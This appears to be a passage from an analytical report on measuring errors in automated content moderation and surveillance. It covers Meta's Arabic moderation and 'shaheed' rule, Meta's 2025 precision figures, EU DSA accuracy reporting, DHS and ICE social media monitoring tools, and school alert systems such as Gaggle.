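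Developers need the controlled gap to decide what to fix. If false positives disappear once the wording is the same, making the model less sensitive to the word "Black" will achieve little, and developers should focus on how it handles reclaimed slurs. Researchers also need the controlled gap when they compare how much hate different groups receive. One who used Hy4 for this would undercount misogyny and might report that women face less abuse than they do.

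The raw gap matters more to the people whose posts the system removes. Suppose it wrongly flags half of all harmless posts that contain a reclaimed slur and 1% of other harmless posts, whichever group they mention. In a community where 6% of harmless posts contain such a slur, the false positive rate is:

(6% × 50%) + (94% × 1%) = 3.9%

Suppose a moderation system wrongly removes 1% of harmless posts from a community that never uses reclaimed slurs, and almost four times that share from a community that does. A test that swaps group names would find no gap between them. Members of the second community are harmed just the same, whether the system reacts to their group's name or to the way they talk. Dialect can cause a gap that this test misses in the same way.

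As in the dialect studies, raw gaps depend on the choice of texts. If HateCheck had included twice as many reclaimed slurs, GLM's 10.4% would probably have been higher. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem. It used GPT-5-mini to label statements that older LLMs had written about 34 groups. Compared with human labels, GPT-5-mini's F1 was 0.75 for statements about Asian people, 0.76 for Black people and 0.96 for Christians, and its most common error was to call harmless statements hateful. The statements about each group had different wording and probably different shares of hate, which affects F1. The gap might come from the group names, the wording or the share of hateful statements, and the published figures aren't enough to separate these causes.

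The controlled gap has the opposite weakness because it covers only sentences that make sense for every group, which leaves out reclaimed slurs, in-jokes and stereotypes that apply to only one group. Neither gap measures how often a platform wrongly removes a community's posts. That would require a random sample of the community's posts, labeled by people who know how its members talk, and none of these audits had one.

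## What platforms removed: re-reviewed posts and published error figures

The audits and tests above used texts that researchers had written or selected. Researchers have a harder time checking whether a platform's real removals were justified, because often only the platform and the author can still see a removed post. They have to ask authors for deleted posts or rely on what platforms publish about their own mistakes.

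### Deleted Facebook posts in Arabic

In May 2021, protests over evictions in East Jerusalem grew into an eleven-day war between Israel and Hamas, and many Arab users complained that Facebook was deleting posts supporting Palestinians. For *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen collected some of those posts through a form that one of them shared with about 10,000 Facebook followers, mostly Arabs. The form asked for deleted posts that had also led Facebook to restrict their accounts. The researchers received 588 responses in two weeks and kept the 448 that included the full text and details. About 82% concerned the conflict, and 41% were about Hamas and other parts of what the researchers call the Palestinian resistance.

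Ten crowdworkers from Arab countries judged each post, without knowing that it came from Facebook or that anyone had deleted it. They read an Arabic summary of Facebook's rules, marked any rule the post broke, and then said whether they personally thought it should be removed. The researchers mixed in 50 posts with obvious answers and discarded the work of anyone who got fewer than 80% of them right.

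Annotators found no violation in 59.4% of the judgements and personally wanted the post left up in 71.2%. The table shows how the ten judgements on each post divided.

| Annotators' verdict | By Facebook's rules | By their own opinion |
|---|---|---|
| At least seven of ten would keep the post | 236 posts (53%) | 278 posts (62%) |
| More evenly divided | 65 (15%) | 98 (22%) |
| At least seven of ten would remove it | 147 (33%) | 72 (16%) |

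The annotators seem to have taken the rules seriously, since they often marked violations in posts they would have left up themselves. They agreed more about the rules (a kappa of 0.52) than about their own preferences (0.37). They tended to support removing attacks on groups, including Jews, and to clear posts that supported Palestinians.

Some deletions look like plain misreadings. One post, "Ignorant Muslim woman means ignorant nation. Seek knowledge", argues for educating women, and only one annotator in ten wanted it removed. Another asked God to have mercy on Sheikh Ahmed Yassin, the founder of Hamas. The annotators saw an ordinary prayer for a dead man, but Facebook banned praise of people involved in terrorism and lists Hamas as a terrorist organisation, so whoever removed the post may have applied the rule as Facebook intended. The same could be true of many of the posts about armed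 groups. Magdy and colleagues' conclusion that Facebook misapplied its rules to most of the posts is too strong, because some of the disagreement is about what the rules should forbid.

The sample also can't show how often Facebook wrongly deletes Arabic posts. Users chose which deletions to submit, during a campaign to give the app one-star ratings, and 93% of them called Facebook "highly biased". People are more likely to send in a post they consider harmless than one they are ashamed of, which probably inflates the share of unjustified removals. But users may have left out posts that Facebook had already restored. Only 4% of the responses came from Palestine, compared with 44% from Egypt. Two of the three researchers disclose that they sympathise with the Palestinians, and the study had no Hebrew posts or non-Arab annotators for comparison.

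### Software, reviewers or rules

A better-informed account comes from BSR, a consultancy that Meta hired after the Oversight Board called for an independent investigation of bias in Arabic and Hebrew moderation. BSR examined internal data from May 2021 and published its findings in September 2022. It found wrong removals and missed violations in both languages. After adjusting for the number of speakers in the region, it found more wrong removals in Arabic and more missed violations in Hebrew. BSR published no error rates, because Meta's data weren't reliable enough to disclose in detail. It also had no data on how often posts in each language broke the rules, so it couldn't calculate what the removal rates should have been.

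Part of the difference arose because Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so it was much more likely to detect suspect Arabic posts before anyone reported them. BSR thought the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate on the Palestinian dialect, which is less common than some others.

Human reviewers made mistakes too. Meta may have sent posts to reviewers who spoke Arabic but not the relevant dialect, and on peak days cases rose as much as tenfold. A contractor's employee, working from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, added #AlAqsa to a blocklist. Facebook's software then hid the hashtag from search results, although people were using it for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites.

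The rules themselves were also a problem, one that a more accurate classifier or a better reviewer would not have fixed. Meta's list of dangerous organisations partly follows US terrorism designations, which focus disproportionately on Muslim groups. Hamas governed Gaza, so a resident who praised the local government for repairing a road could break the rule against praising terrorists, while an Israeli who praised the Israeli government for the same thing would not. Breaking this rule also carried especially heavy penalties. BSR concluded that Meta's policies and practices had unintentionally discriminated, though it found no evidence that Meta intended to do so.

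Some errors can't be assigned to only one of these causes. Meta trains classifiers on reviewers' decisions, so a reviewer who misunderstands Palestinian Arabic can cause the software to repeat the mistake.

Meta made several changes after the review. Meta (2023) reported that it had launched a Hebrew classifier and would add software to identify Arabic dialects. Meta (2024) described replacing the ban on "praise" with a narrower ban on "glorification" and allowing more discussion of subjects such as elections and peace agreements. In November 2024 the company began sending Arabic posts to moderators likely to understand the dialect. Meta (2025) expected this to reduce errors, but its update gave no error rates from before and after the change.

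Two years after the review, the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 argued in *Israel and Palestine* that Meta still moderated Palestinian content too heavily and Hebrew incitement too lightly. Internal documents cited by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre indicated that Meta had no measure of "policy precision" for Hebrew. Meta replied that it had several other ways to check accuracy, including evaluation by Hebrew-speaking auditors.

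### The rule on "shaheed"

Meta's former rule on the Arabic word "shaheed" led to the removal of harmless posts even when moderators applied it correctly. The word has meanings besides "martyr", but Meta treated it as praise and removed the post whenever it referred to someone on the company's list of dangerous individuals, while allowing it in other contexts. A newspaper that called a Hamas commander "the shaheed" when reporting his death would have broken the rule, even if the report wasn't meant as praise.

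Meta asked the Oversight Board for advice in 2023, acknowledging that the rule could remove posts never meant to support terrorism. The Board's 2024 opinion found "strong reason to believe" that the rule was removing a substantial amount of such material, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board weighs in on Meta’s most-moderated word*. It recommended that Meta remove these posts only if they broke another rule or contained one of three signs of violence: a picture of a weapon, a statement of intent to carry or use one (or a call to do so), or a reference to an attack that Meta lists. News reports, neutral discussion and condemnation could stay up even with those signs. The Board was finishing its opinion when Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. It then examined how people were using the word during the war and kept its recommendations, as it explained in *Meta Must Loosen Restriction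 on Online Speech in Arabic-speaking and Muslim Communities*.

Meta had suggested using six signs of violence. It accepted the Oversight Board's three in July 2024 after testing them on real posts, according to its *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024). The Board has said that the old rule led to unfair removals for millions of users, a claim outsiders can't easily check. The Board had also asked Meta to publish the accuracy of the classifiers that enforce this policy, in a form comparable across languages or regions, but Meta declined.

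The change also affects what counts as an error. An auditor would have marked the removal of the newspaper's post as correct under the old rule, but the same removal is a false positive under the new one. Accuracy figures based on a platform's own rules therefore can't show that a rule is too broad.

### Fewer mistakes and more missed harm

In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced in a video (*More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*) that the company would remove less content. Another executive, Joel Kaplan, wrote that automatically scanning for every kind of violation had caused "too many mistakes and too much content being censored", as quoted in eMarketer's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025*, the company removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and 10% to 20% of those removals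 may have been mistakes. The estimate excludes action against large spam attacks.

Meta turned off some automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several reviews before a removal. For less serious violations, it began to rely more on user reports. Mistakes in the United States fell by half between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of March 2025. By August, Meta reported in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that the drop was more than 75%.

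Meta also removed fewer hateful posts, 3.4 million in the first quarter of 2025 compared with 7.4 million a year earlier, according to eMarketer. SMEX, a digital rights organisation in Lebanon, argues that the drop in mistakes is largely a by-product of moderating less. The arithmetic supports part of this argument. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts and 15% of those removals are wrong, which makes 150 mistakes. If it lowers the error rate to 10% but still removes 1,000 posts, it makes 100 mistakes, a drop of a third. To cut mistakes by 75%, it would also have to remove about 60% fewer posts. Meta's removals did become more accurate, but an improvement of that size couldn't account for most of the reported drop in mistakes.

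Removing fewer posts is only worthwhile if it doesn't leave much more harm online. Meta measures this with prevalence, an estimate of the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. It reported little change in most categories. The clearest exception was violent and graphic content on Facebook.

| Period | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
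| First quarter of 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and procedures, which affected labelling |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

Prevalence also rose in the second quarter of 2025, and Meta attributed that increase to its efforts to reduce mistakes. So the company acknowledges that the new approach let more violent content through. The table can't show how much more, because the largest jump came when Meta changed how reviewers labelled its samples. The measure may have changed again in 2026, as Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) said the company would start using AI to measure prevalence. If similar models both remove posts and measure what is left, the measurement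 may miss the same harmful posts that the removal missed.

Bullying on Facebook rose slightly in early 2025, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%. Meta did not list hate speech among the exceptions, but an overall figure could hide a rise in attacks on one group. BSR had recommended tracking hate by the group it targets, and the Oversight Board later urged Meta to do so. Meta dropped the idea in 2025, citing limited resources. Prevalence also depends on views, so a threat that only a few people see barely affects it.

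After Meta changed its policy, hateful comments directed at US lawmakers rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000, and bullying comments from 15,700 to 39,900, according to an outside count covered in Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. Some of the increase may have other causes, since a new president took office two weeks after Meta announced the policy. Comments on politicians' pages are also an unusual sample. Even so, the count shows that abuse of particular people can rise sharply while prevalence across the whole platform stays stable.

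### What a precision of 91% covers

In December 2025, Meta began publishing the worldwide precision of its removals, meaning the share that were correct. Precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram in the third quarter of that year, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). By mid-2026 it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Meta also estimated that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. Because nearly all posts are harmless, that share is close to the false positive rate. Users post hundreds of billions of items each quarter, so a rate just under 0.1% would mean hundreds of millions of wrong removals.

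These averages provide little information about hate speech removals. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that overall precision mostly reflects the areas with the most removals. In the first quarter of 2025, Meta acted on 366 million pieces of spam, about a hundred times the number of posts it acted on for hate speech. Even if every removal for hate speech had been wrong, overall precision would have dropped by less than one percentage point.

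Averages can also hide a problem in one community. Suppose a community writes 2% of all posts, and Meta wrongly removes 1% of those posts but only 0.07% of everyone else's. The community's posts are about 14 times as likely to be wrongly removed, yet the overall rate is below 0.1%.

To estimate precision, Meta has its own labellers check a sample of removed content against its rules. Meta's *Precision* (2025) states that two people may check an item, with a third to settle disagreements. This can catch a careless decision, but labellers who don't know the dialect may repeat the original mistake. Meta's count of wrong removals also combines errors by software with errors by human reviewers, so it doesn't show whether classifiers have improved or Meta has given them fewer decisions to make.

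### Accuracy reports under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act requires more detail, including the accuracy and error rate of platforms' automated moderation, as the European Commission explains. The first reports in a standard format were due in February 2026, according to the Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). The format separates automated from human decisions and asks for accuracy, precision and recall by service and language, according to Kieran Maynard's guide to the reports. Recall is especially useful because it accounts for missed harm, which Meta's precision figures don't cover.

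The law requires this breakdown only for the official languages of EU countries, which don't include Arabic, and it doesn't require separate figures for dialects. A platform could therefore report high accuracy in French without disclosing how it treats Arabic speakers in Marseille.

In the EU in the second half of 2025, TikTok's automated systems handled, without human review, 93.8% of the violating content it acted on, and the company reported that 97.6% of automated decisions were "confirmed as correct", according to Social Media Today. Unlike Meta's precision figure, the 97.6% covers only automated decisions. But if "confirmed" means that nobody successfully appealed, it would count every wrong removal that the author didn't appeal as correct. The most common reasons for removal were regulated goods and sensitive or mature themes, so even if the overall figure is accurate, users could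 learn little from it about hate speech.

### Why appeal reversals are not false positive rates

Platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions about EU users' posts and accounts in the Digital Services Act's first two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). This is good evidence that many people were affected by wrong decisions and that complaining can work. The total isn't an error rate because it excludes correct decisions and mistakes that nobody challenged.

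A reversal rate can be just as misleading. Suppose users write 1,000,000 posts, of which 985,000 are harmless. The platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly. Five hundred authors appeal, and the platform restores 220 posts.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 1,000 wrong removals out of 985,000 harmless posts | 0.1% |
| Share of removals that were wrong | 1,000 out of 10,000 | 10% |
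| Appeal reversal rate | 220 restored out of 500 appeals | 44% |

The reversal rate depends on who appeals and who decides. It rises if people with weak cases stop appealing, even though the platform's original decisions are no worse, and falls if reviewers reject good appeals. In Magdy and colleagues' sample, users appealed against about two-thirds of the deletions, or roughly 300, but only 16 (around 5%) got the restriction lifted. Most annotators found no violation in more than half of the posts, so that 5% is a poor measure of how often Facebook was wrong. BSR found that when people don't appeal against a mistaken penalty, it stays on their account and can make their other posts harder to find.

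Many users who feel wronged have broken a rule. Meta offers some first-time offenders a short course that clears their record, and nearly half of those who answered its survey hadn't known the rule they broke. A complaint from one of these users could be a reasonable objection to an obscure rule, but it wouldn't be evidence of a classifier error.

EU users can also take a dispute to an independent body. These bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved in one period, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, accepts complaints about both removals and harmful posts that a platform left up (*Transparency Report*, 2026). Its overall reversal rate therefore combines false positives with false negatives. It received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, and Davies (2026), reporting for Euronews,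 describes missed hate speech in 70% of 1,400 reviewed cases. People brought those cases because they thought the platform was wrong, so the 70% can't be applied to all hate online.

Some reversals don't involve a judgement about the post. TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* reports that the centre ruled against platforms in more than three-quarters of its decisions, including cases that the user won because the platform never sent the content. A platform could therefore lower that rate by sending the content, without making its classifiers or reviewers more accurate.

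## Surveillance by governments and schools: documents, cases and surveys

When Facebook wrongly removes a post, the author usually gets a notice and can appeal. When a government agency or a school does the monitoring, the author may not learn of a flag until someone comes to ask questions. Most of what outsiders know about this monitoring comes from contracts, manuals and official forms, many of which journalists and civil liberties groups obtained through records requests. These documents are good evidence of what an agency bought or asked for but much weaker evidence of which features its staff use, and they rarely include an error rate.

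### Emotion charts for border officers

Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the part of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that polices the border, has bought ONYX, software from the Australian company Fivecast that labels emotions in posts. According to 404 Media's *The A.I. Surveillance Tool DHS Uses to Detect ‘Sentiment and Emotion’*, CBP made five payments for Fivecast software between August 2019 and September 2022. The payments total about $3.4 million.

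A Fivecast product overview advertises charts of a target's anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise over time. These are Ekman's six basic emotions. One sample chart has peaks of anger and disgust in early 2020. An analyst couldn't tell from the peaks whether the person was angry with the government, a landlord or the pandemic. At best, the labels would reflect how the posts sounded, which can differ from what their author felt.

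Emotion charts are one of many features in ONYX, which also searches for "risk terms" and for objects in pictures. In Fivecast's demonstration, the user enters phrases associated with the Boogaloo movement, a far-right paramilitary network, and picks one of the accounts that come up. ONYX then collects everything the account has posted and maps its connections. The documents show that CBP paid for software that can chart emotions, but not that an officer ever relied on a chart or stopped a traveller because of one. 404 Media therefore went further than the documents when its headline said DHS was using the tool to detect emotion.

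CBP told 404 Media that it analyses public information about travellers who it believes may threaten public safety, national security or lawful trade. In documents from May 2023, CBP wrote that a tool called ONYX would enhance its "tactical targeting, analysis and vetting capabilities". But after publishing those documents in April 2025, it said that ONYX is not used for vetting or for processing travel applications, according to 404 Media's *The AI Tools CBP Is Using to Scan Social Media*. CBP may have changed how it uses ONYX, or it may mean something narrower by "vetting" in the later statement.

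The better emotion classifiers match readers' judgements far more often than chance, so the term "junk science", which Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) applied to such tools, is too strong for emotion labels in general. But no published account of CBP's purchases includes a test of ONYX's labels, and a tool that does reasonably well on ordinary English tweets may do much worse on the languages and dialects of the travellers who interest CBP.

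### Giant Oak and the analysts' choices

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the DHS agency that arrests and deports immigrants, used a system called Giant Oak Search Technology (GOST) to look for "derogatory" material about visa holders and applicants. An analyst entered a name or other details, and GOST returned a ranking from 0 to 100. According to 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Database for Finding ‘Derogatory’ Online Speech*, the ranking estimated relevance to the analyst's mission, not hostility. Analysts reviewed the posts and pictures themselves and could give images a thumbs up or thumbs down.

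DHS's *Privacy Threshold Analysis* (2023), an internal form that the department approved in 2019 and later released, describes the human review more fully. ICE investigators uploaded 30 to 50 details about each person, then checked whether the results were about the right person and had any value. Each result they selected as valuable also influenced how GOST ranked the results of later searches. Human review could therefore reinforce a bias as well as correct it. If investigators tended to select angry political posts, GOST could learn to rank such posts higher and show more of them to later investigators.

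ICE's Office of Professional Responsibility, which handles staff misconduct and staff safety, used GOST differently. The office chose words that might imply violence towards ICE, along with the names of employees under threat, and got a daily report of posts containing them. The report included a screenshot of each post and the account name. Staff used this to decide whether a threat was credible and, if so, passed it to investigators. They could presumably look up the rest of the conversation, but the form doesn't require it. A reviewer who relied on the screenshot would have had little more context than the software.

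ICE has paid Giant Oak more than $10 million since 2017, and a DHS contract with the company ended in August 2022. DHS lists the system as retired. Shah (2025), in *Five Findings from an Analysis of the US Department of Homeland Security*, suspects that many such programs are still running, but gives no evidence that this one is. The published accounts also leave out key figures, such as how many people lost a visa over a post and how often analysts misread posts.

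### Threats to ICE and criticism of ICE

ICE has since explicitly asked contractors for sentiment labels. In an undated statement of objectives, online by early 2025, ICE said that threats against its staff had increased over two years, that many began online, and that people had gone on to attack its facilities and employees' homes. It asked for a service that would monitor social media in real time, rate sentiment as positive, neutral or negative, provide psychological profiles and locate people who made threats. The contractor would report the number of threats and the "total number of negative references to ICE". The request is nearly identical to one from 2020, which led to a $5.5 million contract with the defence contractor Barbaricum, according to The Intercept.

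Protecting staff from violence is a legitimate reason to look for threats, but counting negative references is a different task. Suppose a restaurant owner posts, "ICE is killing this place. Half my kitchen is too scared to come to work." A keyword search for threats might flag the post, and a competent reviewer would quickly dismiss it. But a count of negative references would correctly include it. More accurate software would not mistake the post for a threat, but it would also make the record of criticism more complete.

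Maxwell (2026) reports in *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users* that a later ICE work statement, from May 2025, also has contractors classify posts as positive, neutral or negative towards the agency. The report draws on an investigation by the university and the *Christian Science Monitor*. YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026), a report from a small news site, adds that contractors were to track a user's emotions over days, weeks or months. In September 2025, ICE gave the work to Amivero, a Virginia company, under an order worth up to $8.2 million over three years. The work statement shows what ICE ordered, but neither report includes an example of an emotion label produced under the contract or of a decision based on one.

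ICE's privacy assessment, according to YAC News, describes a narrower practice, in which every tool searches for keywords that suggest a threat. Even a narrow search can produce more posts than people can read. Federal contract data list an average of 15 full-time staff on the Amivero order. At one minute per post, 15 people could read 7,200 posts in an eight-hour day. ICE has also bought licences for Zignal Labs, a monitoring platform, under a separate five-year contract worth $5.7 million. Zignal advertises that it analyses more than eight billion posts a day, according to Jacobin's *ICE Will Use AI to Surveil Social Media* (2025). If software flagged one in a million of those, it would produce 8,000 alerts a day. ICE presumably searches a small part of that stream, but software would still have to discard nearly everything before anyone saw it.

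The purchases have continued. *ICE contract reveals AI social media monitoring capabilities, raises surveillance questions* (Kimery, 2026) describes a new contract with Hootsuite that covers AI monitoring of social media, image recognition and analysis of old posts.

The best-documented consequences for individuals don't involve a known classifier error. In June 2026 two ICE agents approached Paigelynn Gonyea, a content creator in New York, while she was working at a polling site. Maxwell reports that they gave her a written warning over a post naming the agent who shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis, and asked her to delete it. Gonyea refused. DHS later alleged that she had posted the agent's home address, which she denies, and prosecutors have reportedly not charged her. Nothing published shows whether software found the post or how it labelled it.

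Lauren Regan, a lawyer who has represented several people investigated over their posts, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the cases she had seen involved rude remarks about ICE and "nothing that comes close to true threats". Her clients may not be typical, because people who had made serious threats might be less likely to turn to a civil liberties lawyer, or to be free to do so. DHS denies that it conducts mass surveillance or tries to suppress speech, and cites an 8,000% increase in death threats against its officers, but it declined to give the annual count behind that figure. An 8,000% increase could mean a rise from 1 threat to 81 or from 100 to 8,100, so the percentage alone is little help in judging how much monitoring is justified.

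### What the official inventory records

US agencies must publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI. DHS released its 2025 inventory in January 2026. *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026) counts 238 uses in it. DHS classed 55 as "high-impact" and 134 as not high-impact. It had presumed the other 49 were high-impact but then decided they weren't.

A use's class determines which safeguards apply. Under the Trump administration's rules, a use is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Law enforcement uses are presumed high-impact, but officials can set that presumption aside. In most such cases, DHS argued that the software only supports a decision, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026).

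One entry describes how CBP analyses social media with a tool whose vendor DHS calls NexisXplore. The table summarises a copy of DHS's *Open Source and Social Media Analysis* from the 2025 inventory.

| Subject | DHS's answer |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Finding possible threats, and travellers who may need further inspection |
| Risk class | High-impact |
| In operation since | 1 January 2025 |
| Human review | An officer or analyst checks the results, which are never the sole basis for action |
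| Testing before deployment | In progress |
| Impact assessment and independent review | In progress |
| Staff training | In progress |
| Appeal process | Established |

DHS was therefore still doing "pre-deployment" testing about a year after CBP began using the tool. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet the minimum safeguards for high-impact tools or stop using them. The entry does not mention emotion labels and gives no error rates. The only mistake DHS anticipates is mislabelling an object. As a safeguard against bias, DHS cites the vendor's training of the tool on a range of language types and "vernaculars". This is a sensible precaution, but only a test with speakers of those dialects could show whether it worked.

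The appeal process also depends on people knowing that there is something to appeal, but Shah's organisation, the advocacy group Just Futures Law, concluded from the previous inventory that DHS does not tell people when it has used AI on them. A traveller who doesn't know that a post led to an inspection has no reason to appeal against how the post was read. One CBP social media tool also reportedly keeps personal information for 75 years, according to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*.

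Reviewers disagree about how complete the inventory is. Hendrix found that more than 80% of the risk-management fields were empty, probably in large part because agencies don't have to apply the extra safeguards to uses that aren't classed as high-impact. DHS put 183 uses, or 77% of the total, in that group. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in February 2026 that the inventory contained the required information, but an agency can fill in every required field without publishing a false positive rate. *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the records provide little detail about how well the immigration enforcement tools perform. *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that DHS and ICE have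 failed to meet even the administration's minimal standards.

DHS has cited human review as a reason to put tools in a lower risk class. In its analysis of an earlier inventory, the law and policy journal Just Security objected that officials may still use a tool's findings in an investigation or prosecution after a person has reviewed them, and that people tend to defer to automated results. The objection is a good one, but it doesn't show that reviewers at CBP or ICE defer too much. To find out, DHS could record how often reviewers reject a flag and have independent reviewers judge a sample of the same posts without seeing the software's output.

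### School alerts in numbers

Schools have produced better figures, because some districts track what their alerts turn out to be. Thousands of US school districts use products such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert, which scan what students write on school accounts and devices for signs that they might hurt themselves or others. The table combines figures from *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press report, and *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, an earlier investigation by the AP and the *Seattle Times*.

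| District | Period | Gaggle alerts | What is known about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | 10 months | More than 1,200 incidents | School officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues |
| Polk County, Florida | 4 years | Nearly 500 | 72 led to involuntary hospitalisation |
| Vancouver, Washington | 1 year | Nearly 2,200 students flagged | About 10% of all students |

In Lawrence, the officials' verdicts imply that a little over a third of the alerts were correct. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. Natasha Torkzaban, a former student, said Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

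A precision of one in three is far better than the 3.8% in the earlier example of searching for rare harmful posts. One reason may be that schools also look for students at risk of suicide, and suicidal thoughts are much more common among teenagers than plans for an attack. Another is that reviewers have probably already removed many false alarms. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, Gaggle says "trained safety professionals" check flagged material before it reaches the school. A lawsuit against the Lawrence district, however, alleges that outside contractors do this work. If Gaggle's account is right, the Lawrence figure measures the software and its reviewers together, and the software alone must be less precise.

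The figure's accuracy also depends on the officials' judgement. They may have dismissed some students who were in real trouble, or counted minor rule-breaking as a genuine issue. Nobody reads everything that produced no alert, so the data can't show how many at-risk students the system missed.

Alert rates in the table vary widely. Vancouver's alerts covered about one student in ten in a year. Polk County, with more than 100,000 students, averaged about 125 alerts a year, or roughly one per 800 students. Differences between the students are unlikely to explain most of this gap. Polk County's count covers only alerts that reached the district's safety program, so it may leave out less serious ones. Districts can also choose different settings, and Lawrence changed its own to reduce false alarms.

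In Vancouver, about one student in four at an arts school had triggered an alert. One of them, Bryn, was called to the principal's office over a short story with a mildly violent scene. Fiction would be an obvious source of false alarms, as quoted speech is, because the violent words belong to a character. But the alert rate may also have been higher because arts students write more on their school accounts, and the published numbers aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

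### From an alert to an arrest

The worst outcome in Lurye's report followed a joke by a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee. In August 2023, her friends teased her about her tan in a chat on their school accounts and called her Mexican. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she answered, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her the same morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and she could not speak to her parents until the next day. A court then put her under house arrest for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required a psychological evaluation.

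Her mother blames technology that picks up "random words" without looking at context. Flagging the message was arguably the most defensible step, because it was worded as a threat to kill people of a particular nationality, and a school would want an adult to read it. The adults could then read the rest of the chat, and they still treated her as dangerous. Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence against a school to the police immediately. Such a law leaves staff little time to find out whether a message was a joke, so human review may be nominal and not affect the outcome.

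Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had not used the product as intended, which is to find early warning signs before police need to be involved. "I wish that was treated as a teachable moment," he said. His point is reasonable, but Gaggle sells to districts in states with such laws and knows how they must respond to an alert, so it has to include that response when it weighs the harm of a false one.

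Alerts from other platforms can also lead to arrests. In Florida, a girl joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's software detected the comment, the company told the FBI, and police arrested her at school within hours.

### The case for monitoring students

School officials in Lawrence say Gaggle has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If even a few of those students would otherwise have died, many parents would accept hundreds of needless conversations with a counsellor. Anne Costello, a school board member, made this argument in 2024, saying "sometimes you have to look at the trade for the greater good". Lightspeed's chief of staff, Amy Bennett, says its software helps understaffed schools to be "proactive rather than punitive". Chele Pierce, a counsellor in Vancouver, finds even false alarms useful because they let her meet students she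 doesn't know.

This defence is strongest where an alert leads to a talk with someone like Pierce, but it still rests on the schools' own accounts. The Lawrence count doesn't show whether a friend or teacher would have raised the alarm anyway, and no one appears to have compared how many students came to harm in similar districts with and without the software.

The hospitalisations in Polk County are harder to interpret. About one alert in seven led to a student's involuntary examination under Florida's Baker Act, which applies to people who pose a risk to themselves or others. Some of those 72 examinations may have saved a life, but Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, says that many children remember such an examination as traumatic and damaging. Counting an alert simply as a true positive would hide the fact that it can correctly identify a student in distress and still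 lead to a response that makes things worse.

Current and former students in Lawrence, including young journalists and artists, sued the school district in 2025. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court*, they allege "drag-net searches and seizures" of everything students express, without any suspicion of wrongdoing. The district asked the judge to dismiss the case, partly because it no longer used Gaggle. Smith found in *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* that the district had switched to ManagedMethods, which offers the same kind of monitoring, without telling the court. The students object to searching everyone, so a more accurate product wouldn't resolve their complaint.

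### What the people watched think

Interviews suggest that many social media users would object to emotion recognition even if it worked. Andalibi and Buss interviewed 13 adults in the United States for *The Human in Emotion Recognition on Social Media*. The interviewees saw emotions as intimate and open to manipulation by others, and many found the technology invasive. In Grill and Andalibi's *Attitudes and Folk Theories of Data Subjects on Transparency and Accuracy* (2022), some people wanted more accurate systems, but accurate inferences also made people uncomfortable and seemed to threaten their control over what others knew about them.

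In *Data Subjects’ Conceptualizations of and Attitudes Toward Automatic Emotion Recognition-Enabled Wellbeing Interventions*, Roemmich and Andalibi asked about a more sympathetic use, in which a platform detects distress and offers help. Attitudes were still mostly negative, although a minority saw possible benefits for other people, such as preventing serious harm. All three studies come from one research group at the University of Michigan and rely on small interview samples, so they are useful for finding out why people object but can't show how many do. The interviewees were also mostly reacting to a technology they had to imagine.

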